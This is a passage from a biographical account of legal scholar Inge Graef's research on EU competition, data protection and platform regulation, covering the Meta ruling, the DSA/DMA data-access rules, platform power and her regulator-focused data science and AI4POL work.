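Facebook shows how often that happens. Between 2019 and 2023, authorities used all three laws against the way it collected and used people's data:

- **Competition law.** In February 2019 the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, found that Facebook had abused its dominant position by making users accept the collection of their data from other websites and apps.
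- **Consumer law.** In April 2019 Facebook agreed with the Commission and national consumer authorities to explain in its terms that it pays for the free service by selling advertising based on users' data.
- **Data protection law.** The Irish data protection authority fined the company in January 2023 because it had no valid legal ground under the GDPR for using people's data to personalise advertising.

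In *Fairness and enforcement* (2018), Graef, Clifford and Valcke argued that fairness could connect competition, consumer and data protection law because it underlies all three. Article 102 prohibits unfair trading conditions, consumer law prohibits unfair contract terms, and the GDPR requires companies to process data fairly. Graef and her co-authors wanted to use this common basis to align the protection people get and the way authorities enforce it.

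In a companion article, *Pre-formulated Declarations of Data Subject Consent*, Clifford, Graef and Valcke noted that the GDPR arguably no longer lets a company make access to a service depend on consent to data use. In practice, people still had to accept the whole of a standard privacy policy or go without the service. A data protection authority would ask whether such consent was free, a consumer authority whether the terms were unbalanced, and a competition authority whether a dominant firm was exploiting users who had no alternative.

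Fairness plays a different role in each law, though. The GDPR's duty applies to a village football club as well as to Facebook, whereas Article 102 applies only to dominant firms. An authority that treated the standards as identical would demand either too much of the club or too little of Facebook.

Graef and Sean van Berlo, then a research assistant at Tilburg, took up this difference in *Towards Smarter Regulation in the Areas of Competition, Data Protection and Consumer Law* (2020). Competition law gives dominant firms a "special responsibility", so conduct that is lawful for a small firm can be unlawful for a dominant one. Graef and Van Berlo wanted data protection and consumer law to take market power into account as well. A regulator might, for example, demand stronger proof that consent was free when users had no realistic alternative. They also wanted data protection authorities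 to enforce the existing rules more vigorously against powerful firms, which requires no new law.

Graef presented these ideas in November 2020 at LSTS, a research group at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, and applied them to the forthcoming Digital Services Act (LSTS, 2020). The laws that followed demand more of large companies. The Digital Services Act places extra duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the DMA forbids gatekeepers from combining personal data across their services without consent. Legislators could have taken this approach from EU telecoms law, which had imposed special duties on powerful operators for years, so it need not have come from Graef's article.

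### The Meta ruling

The Bundeskartellamt's case against Facebook depended on whether a competition authority may apply the GDPR. By the authority's count, Facebook had more than 95 per cent of the daily users of social networks in Germany. Anyone who wanted an account had to let the company combine their Facebook data with data from WhatsApp, Instagram and outside websites that used tools such as the "Like" button. The authority held that this condition broke the GDPR, and that imposing it on people who had few alternatives was an abuse. It ordered Facebook to get voluntary consent before combining the data.

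A court in Düsseldorf suspended the order in August 2019 because, in its view, a breach of data protection law did not in itself harm competition. Germany's Federal Court of Justice reinstated the order in 2020, relying more on users' lack of choice than on the GDPR. The Düsseldorf court then referred the question to the EU Court of Justice.

There are good reasons for competition authorities not to apply privacy law. Facebook's lead authority under the GDPR is the Irish one, so if the Bundeskartellamt can interpret the GDPR too, the company may get two different answers about the same practice. Yakovleva, Geursen and Arnbak (2020), in *Kaleidoscopic Data-Related Enforcement in the Digital Age*, warned that such overlapping actions could undermine existing coordination within each field, and argued for a binding mechanism at EU level.

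Graef's articles from before the ruling contain two replies. If the three laws share a concern with fairness, a competition authority that ignores the GDPR misses part of what makes a dominant firm's terms unfair. And if data protection authorities concentrated on the most powerful companies, as she and Van Berlo proposed, competition authorities would have less reason to step in. The second reply is more practical because it leaves the GDPR to the authorities that know it best. But it depends on those authorities acting, and the Irish decision on Facebook's advertising came more than four years after the complaint.

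In July 2023 the Court of Justice ruled, in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*, that a competition authority may find a breach of the GDPR when it needs to do so to establish an abuse. The authority does not take over the data protection authority's job, and it must cooperate:

1. It must check whether a data protection authority or the Court has already ruled on the practice or a similar one. If so, it may not contradict that ruling, though it can still draw its own conclusions under competition law.
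2. If it is unsure what the ruling means, or if a data protection authority is examining the same practice, it must consult that authority.
3. If the data protection authority does not object or reply within a reasonable time, the competition authority may go ahead.

The Court held that dominance does not rule out free consent but is an important factor in deciding whether consent was free. Graef and Van Berlo had proposed a very similar approach in 2020. The Court does not cite academic work in its judgments, so the similarity does not prove that their work influenced the ruling.

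Yakovleva and her co-authors had wanted a body to settle disagreements between authorities, but the ruling gives authorities only a procedure. In the German case, Meta, formerly Facebook, did not withdraw its appeal until October 2024, more than five years after the original order.

### Putting the new data-access rules into practice

By 2023 the DMA and the Digital Services Act were law, and regulators had to work out how to apply them. Graef wrote a CERRE study, *Access to Data and Algorithms*, with computer scientist Laura Edelson and legal scholar Filippo Lancieri (Edelson, Graef and Lancieri, 2023). They counted 54 duties in the two laws to share data or be transparent, and sorted them by who receives the information: regulators, particular private parties, or the public. A fourth group covers what regulators themselves must publish.

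Their main contribution is a seven-step test for data requests that conflict with privacy, security or trade secrets. The request must fit the purpose of the law, cover no more data than that purpose requires, and use the least intrusive method. If a conflict remains, the authority weighs how much the data matters to the law's purpose against the strength of the company's objection, and may then refuse access. The company must explain its objection in detail and state the terms on which it could share the data, because only the company knows what data it has.

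The test matters most for vetted researchers' right to platform data under Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act. Edelson and colleagues thought this right could cover the data used to train algorithms and even the algorithms' code, and that trade secrets should block access completely only in exceptional cases. They also argued that a platform can hardly call it a security risk to show a researcher a dataset that large numbers of its employees can open without serious safeguards.

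Some of their other recommendations were more specific:

- Platforms should publish descriptions of their most requested datasets, and a public database should list every request and the reasons for any refusal.
- Special research grants should count as strong evidence that a researcher has passed the vetting, so that nobody wins funding and then fails to get the data.
- Public databases of online advertisements should describe a target audience only if it includes at least 100 people.
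- Search engines should share a query once enough people in the same region, with the same language and type of device, have typed it on the same day.

Some of the companies affected helped to pay for this work. The study lists Google, Booking.com and TikTok among the CERRE members that gave "support and/or input", along with the British and French media regulators, Ofcom and Arcom. A month after publication, the Commission designated services of all three companies as very large under the Digital Services Act. According to CERRE, membership fees provided 46 per cent of its revenue in 2024, and it also receives contributions to individual projects. Sponsors may comment on drafts, and researchers must consider the comments but need not accept them. The recommendations on researcher access would make the platforms reveal much that they keep secret, which is evidence against the sponsors having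 dictated them. The scope for refusing requests is more favourable to the platforms, though any workable test would have to allow some refusals.

The Commission's detailed rules on researcher access, adopted in July 2025, include a public portal for requests and require platforms to publish an overview of their data. Both measures resemble the study's proposals, but researchers and civil society groups had also been asking for them. The regulator in the platform's home country still decides on each request, which was the arrangement that worried Edelson and colleagues most. In their view, Ireland and Luxembourg had struggled to enforce the GDPR against companies that matter to their economies.

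## Research leadership, grants, teaching and current work, 2022 to 2026

From 2022 Graef helped to run legal research at Tilburg, and more of her own work was about enforcement. By then the EU was adopting the platform and data laws she had advised on, but it was less clear whether regulators could apply them to companies that had far more data and engineers than they did.

### Research posts at Tilburg

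Graef was research director of TILT from 2022 to 2024. Tilburg University also lists her as principal investigator of "Regulating Socio-Technical Change", a programme of about 40 researchers that ended in 2023. In the same years she coordinated Digital Legal Studies, a network of law and technology scholars at Tilburg, Amsterdam, Nijmegen and Maastricht. The Dutch education ministry funds the network.

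Graef leads Tilburg's project within the network, "From regulating human behavior to regulating data", with Bart van der Sloot and Irene Kamara. The project runs until 2029. Graef and Tjaša Petročnik, a doctoral researcher on the project, contributed a chapter on data-driven mergers in healthcare to a 2025 book with almost the same title as the project. Graef had raised the general problem of data-driven mergers in 2015, when she discussed Google's purchase of Nest. She and Van der Sloot also edited *The Legal Consistency of Technology Regulation in Europe*.

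Graef is now Vice Dean for Research at Tilburg Law School and director of its Graduate Law School. A job advertisement on AcademicTransfer shows that she was vice dean by February 2026. According to Tilburg University's *Research Support Tilburg Law School*, the vice dean works with the departments' research coordinators and a support team, which handles matters including grants, scientific integrity and help for doctoral supervisors. She is still an associate professor.

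### INCA and the political influence of platforms

Graef led Tilburg's part of INCA ("Increase Corporate Political Responsibility and Accountability"), an EU-funded project that ran from October 2022 to March 2026. The University of Bologna coordinated the project, which had 12 partners according to Tilburg University's *INCA Horizon Europe project*. The partners included the universities of Barcelona, Wrocław and Tartu.

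INCA was about how Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft affect European democracy. According to *A closer look at how social media impacts democracy*, an entry in the EU's research database CORDIS, the partners wanted to find ways to sustain trust in public institutions and encourage fairer business models, and to clarify how the five companies influence people's opinions. They interviewed people about labour relations in four countries and studied how European media had covered the companies from 2007 to 2022. They also surveyed more than 20,000 people in 15 countries about large platforms, and were still analysing the answers at the end of 2024.

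The researchers looked at how the companies had lobbied over the Digital Services Act and the DMA, both of which Graef studies. According to CORDIS's *INcrease Corporate political responsibility and Accountability (INCA)*, lobbying succeeded when companies framed their arguments in terms that already resonated in the media, and this skill mattered more than the size of their budgets. If so, rules that only make companies disclose their lobbying costs would miss much of their influence. But an argument already popular in the press may be one that legislators would have accepted anyway, and a large budget helps companies hire people who are good at framing.

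Graef spoke at INCA's final conference, in Brussels in January 2026, about codes of conduct for fairer corporate governance in the platform economy. The project also produced advice for managers on treating users, workers and other businesses more fairly, which the Berlin internet institute HIIG published as *Fairness as strategy*. This advice leaves each company to decide what is fair, whereas an authority or court decides under the laws that Graef, Clifford and Valcke compared in 2018.

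### Power over markets, individuals and society

Graef's main publication from INCA is *A typology of platform power and its regulation* (Graef and Bostoen, 2026), written with her Tilburg colleague Friso Bostoen. They argue that lawmakers have dealt with platform power piecemeal, and divide it into three forms:

- **Power over markets** is a platform's effect on competition and innovation.
- **Power over individuals** is its effect on the interests of workers, business users and consumers.
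- **Power over society** is its effect on politics and public opinion. It also includes the growing role of platforms in fields that public bodies used to dominate, such as health and education.

Google could have power over markets, individuals and society. It affects markets when it ranks its own shopping service above competitors, and individuals when it decides what data they must give up to use an account. It has power over society if it recommends political videos to millions of voters or supplies software that schools depend on. A competition authority can define a relevant market for price-comparison services and show that Google dominates general search, but neither finding would help it show that video recommendations had distorted an election.

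Graef and Bostoen find that EU law still falls short because enforcement procedures are long and complex and the rules focus relatively little on power over society. Enforcement was slow in both the German case against Facebook and the dispute over Google's search data.

The gap on power over society is harder to judge. The Digital Services Act already requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate. It does much less about situations such as most schools in a country coming to rely on one company's software. This can happen without anyone breaking a rule, since each school may have chosen the software freely. Some people would want platform law to address this, while others would leave it to the education ministry.

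Graef and Bostoen suggest consolidation rather than adding more laws to the existing ones. Legislators could combine the rules on platforms in a more focused framework, give one regulator the power to enforce them, or do both.

A single regulator would address a problem that the Digital Clearinghouse could only discuss. Authorities would no longer have to consult each other about the same conduct, as the Court of Justice required in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*, and a platform would be less likely to get conflicting answers. There are two difficulties, though:

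- **Independence.** The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires an independent authority to oversee data protection. The Commission, which enforces the DMA, also proposes laws and pursues political goals, so it could not simply take over the GDPR. A new agency would face the *Meroni* limits on delegated powers, as Graef and Prüfer's data-sharing agency would have done.
- **Delay.** If the only regulator is slow, nobody else can act. The Bundeskartellamt ruled against Facebook's data collection almost four years before the Irish data protection authority fined the company over its advertising. With one regulator for everything, there might have been no early decision.

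Consolidation would also do more to speed up enforcement than to fill the gap on power over society. If the current rules barely cover platforms in schools, legislators would have to add new rules, not just combine the existing ones in one law. Once they reopened the existing laws, companies could lobby to weaken them.

Graef had already preferred enforcement to new legislation in 2020, when she wrote a commentary headlined "Effective Enforcement Matters More Than New Rules" for ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication. At the time, she was also working with Prüfer on a proposal that needed a new law and possibly a new agency. The two positions are compatible if enforcers should use their existing powers fully and legislators should step in only where those powers are insufficient, as she and Prüfer believed they were for market tipping.

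### The Draghi tool and dependence on big tech

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, published a report on EU competitiveness that called for a New Competition Tool. The tool would let the Commission investigate a market that is not working well and seek remedies without first proving that a company broke the law. Graef and the legal scholar Alessia D'Amico wrote in another ProMarket commentary that it could revamp EU competition policy, but that the Commission would have to design it carefully to strike the right balance.

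The tool would suit the kind of problem Graef and Prüfer described in 2021, because a market can tip without anyone committing an abuse. It would also be risky, because if the Commission did not have to prove an abuse, companies would need some other way of knowing when it might intervene.

Graef also wrote an essay in Dutch on how to make the Netherlands less dependent on big tech. It appeared in a 2025 volume of the Royal Dutch Economic Association about economic openness in a time of geopolitical fragmentation, and CORDIS lists it among INCA's publications. This dependence is only partly a competition problem, because the Netherlands would still depend on American suppliers even if three American cloud companies competed hard for Dutch customers.

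### Data science for regulators

Enforcement is slow partly because of limits on what regulators can find out. Graef, Laitenberger and Prüfer (2024) address this problem in *Charting a way forward for the use of data science*, which grew out of their work in the expert group of the EU Observatory on the Online Platform Economy. The article surveys methods and sets out an agenda for regulators, but does not test any tool.

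The methods in the article, many of them based on machine learning, look for patterns that nobody specified in advance, whereas conventional statistics usually starts with a hypothesis and checks it against data. Some regulators already use these methods. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, for example, grouped bank customers by their behaviour to understand who repeatedly went overdrawn. Outside government, researchers trained a neural network to find illegal sales of ivory and pangolins on Twitter.

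For competition law, the most useful application is detecting whether a platform favours its own products. An investigation could go as follows:

1. A program runs searches on the platform and records the price, rating and position of each product. This is called web scraping.
2. Investigators train a model to estimate how much each factor affects a product's position.
3. They check whether the platform's own products rank higher than those factors would predict.
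4. If so, they use their legal powers to demand internal data that could explain the difference.

Suppose an online shop's own batteries rank two places above another brand with the same price and rating. The shop may be favouring itself or may know that customers return the other brand more often. Outsiders cannot see return rates, so they could not tell which explanation is right from scraping alone. Graef and colleagues also warn that the program's searches must resemble those of real customers, or researchers will learn little about what people see.

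They also discuss content moderation. Software that analyses language can estimate how much hate speech remains on a social network. These estimates are less reliable than the product test, because the regulator sees only some of the posts and people disagree about which are harmful. A simpler method is to open a test account in the name of a minor and see whether the platform shows it advertisements. The Digital Services Act forbids platforms from targeting minors with advertising based on profiling, so investigators know what to look for.

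#### What can go wrong

Scraping usually captures only what is online now, so it cannot show how a platform ranked products two years ago. Some platforms let outsiders retrieve data through an official interface, but the platforms choose which data to include, and these interfaces have tended to become less available.

A regulator must also defend its decisions in court, which is harder with machine learning because an algorithm that keeps adapting may not give the same result twice. Graef and colleagues therefore want the tools to support human investigators rather than replace them. They accept less transparency in an early-warning system that staff use only to decide where to look, since people will check its output before the regulator acts on it.

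Another problem is that social media users are not typical of the population. The article claims in its introduction that the new methods make self-reported surveys largely unnecessary, but later recommends checking large, unrepresentative datasets against a small representative survey. The later advice is more convincing, because even a million posts can give a false picture if the people who wrote them are unusual.

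The GDPR also applies to regulators when they analyse personal data, which makes one of the article's proposals hard to defend. Graef and her co-authors suggest that regulators could develop tools to identify groups of people prone to problematic social media use, classify them by the four risk levels in the EU's AI Act, and flag them to the platforms. Those levels apply to AI systems and their uses, not to people. A public authority that searched for vulnerable users and passed the results to social media companies would also create much of the privacy risk that the article warns about.

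#### How to organise the work

An agency can hire its own specialists, as the UK's Competition and Markets Authority did for the data unit it announced in 2018. In 2020, France instead set up PEReN, a central team that any French regulator or ministry can use. Graef and colleagues think the French model is worth considering for countries that are just starting, because it concentrates scarce expertise and the team can study a technology without being confined to a single field such as telecoms or data protection. Later, agencies may need specialists of their own.

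In both countries the specialists work from a central unit and join an investigation when the case team needs them. This uses their time better and may help retain them, because much of the work on a legal case is of little interest to a data scientist. The article compares this arrangement with the team of economists that DG Competition set up in 2003. Those economists help with cases, but also give the commissioner an independent opinion before a decision. Graef and her co-authors conclude that specialists need a clear mandate, because they and the lawyers use different terms and methods.

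Some of this requires little money. They note, citing Stefan Hunt's account of the British authority's experience, that the quickest benefits come from people who can explain a technology to the case team. Such a person can help draft questions to a company or check its technical claims during a meeting.

More broadly, they want regulators to monitor markets systematically and depend less on complaints. An authority that notices harm early can often use a cheaper and more effective remedy. This matters especially in a market about to tip, because it may be too late to restore competition by the time a competitor complains.

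The article also applies Prüfer's theory of tipping to agencies. Those that adopt data science early may produce better investigations, gain influence and pull further ahead. The authors doubt how far the comparison goes, with good reason, because a leading agency loses little by giving its code to a smaller one, while a leading platform gains by keeping its data from competitors.

They recommend that kind of sharing, possibly as open-source code so that others can find mistakes. But platforms could read the code too. A company that knew how a regulator's test accounts behaved might recognise them and treat them better than ordinary users, so it would be safer for regulators to share some tools only among themselves.

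### AI4POL

Graef and Prüfer are continuing this work in AI4POL ("Using Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulators and Policy Makers"), which the EU is funding with about €3 million from January 2025 to December 2027. Prüfer leads the project, and Graef is co-principal investigator and heads the legal part. In *Large-scale study on the effectiveness of European AI legislation*, Prüfer told Univers, Tilburg University's news outlet, that he wanted to support politicians, who "do not have thousands of highly qualified AI experts on staff".

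The partners include the Technical University of Munich, the University of East Anglia, where Prüfer also works, and Visionary Analytics, a consultancy that had supplied research for the data science article. According to IEAI's *AI4POL* (2025), a page by the Munich institute for AI ethics, the advisory board includes AI companies alongside regulators, consumer agencies and civil society groups. These companies know how their systems work, but they also have an interest in how regulators supervise them.

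According to CORDIS, the partners plan to:

- build a language model that translates legal jargon, and a browser plug-in through which people can report whether they understand the law;
- study how to make AI trustworthy in financial services, for example in credit scoring and automated investment advice;
- develop an index and dashboard of threats from high-risk AI in autocratic states, starting with China and Russia.

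Tilburg University describes Graef's part as designing frameworks for governance "of and by AI", which covers both the AI that regulators oversee and the AI they use themselves. For example, a bank that scores loan applicants with an algorithm needs to know what the law allows. If a regulator used an algorithm to choose which banks to inspect, the banks might reasonably want to know how it chose them, and a court might have to decide how much the regulator must reveal. In the data science article, Graef and her co-authors had already argued for more transparency when regulators rely on algorithms.

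Her other recent work is also about putting rules into practice. In a 2026 book chapter, she and D. Buljević draw lessons from regulatory sandboxes in finance and energy, where companies test new products under a regulator's supervision. They apply these lessons to the European data spaces, EU-backed arrangements for sharing data within sectors such as health or transport. In December 2025 she joined a panel on how the Data Act affects small businesses in aftermarkets, such as repairs. In February 2026 she and Pratiksha Ashok, a researcher on AI4POL, gave a talk on big tech's tactics under the Digital Services Act and the DMA.

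### Teaching, supervision and editing

Besides teaching at Tilburg, Graef has taught executives and postgraduates elsewhere, including at the European University Institute in Florence, the College of Europe in Bruges, the Brussels School of Competition and the Grotius Academy in the Netherlands. She also speaks at events for practitioners, including one in November 2025 on recent EU competition judgments.

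Graef and Giorgio Monti supervised Jasper van den Boom's doctorate on regulating competition in digital network industries. The thesis proposes "progressive ecosystem regulation", and Van den Boom defended it at Tilburg in June 2023. It was nominated for two dissertation awards, according to Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf's *Dr. Jasper van den Boom*.

Graef is an editor of *TechReg*, a journal on technology and regulation, and of the *Journal of Competition Law & Economics*, where she was previously an associate editor. She also sits on the international editorial board of *Telecommunications Policy* and edits the Information Technology & Law book series, which Springer and Asser Press publish.
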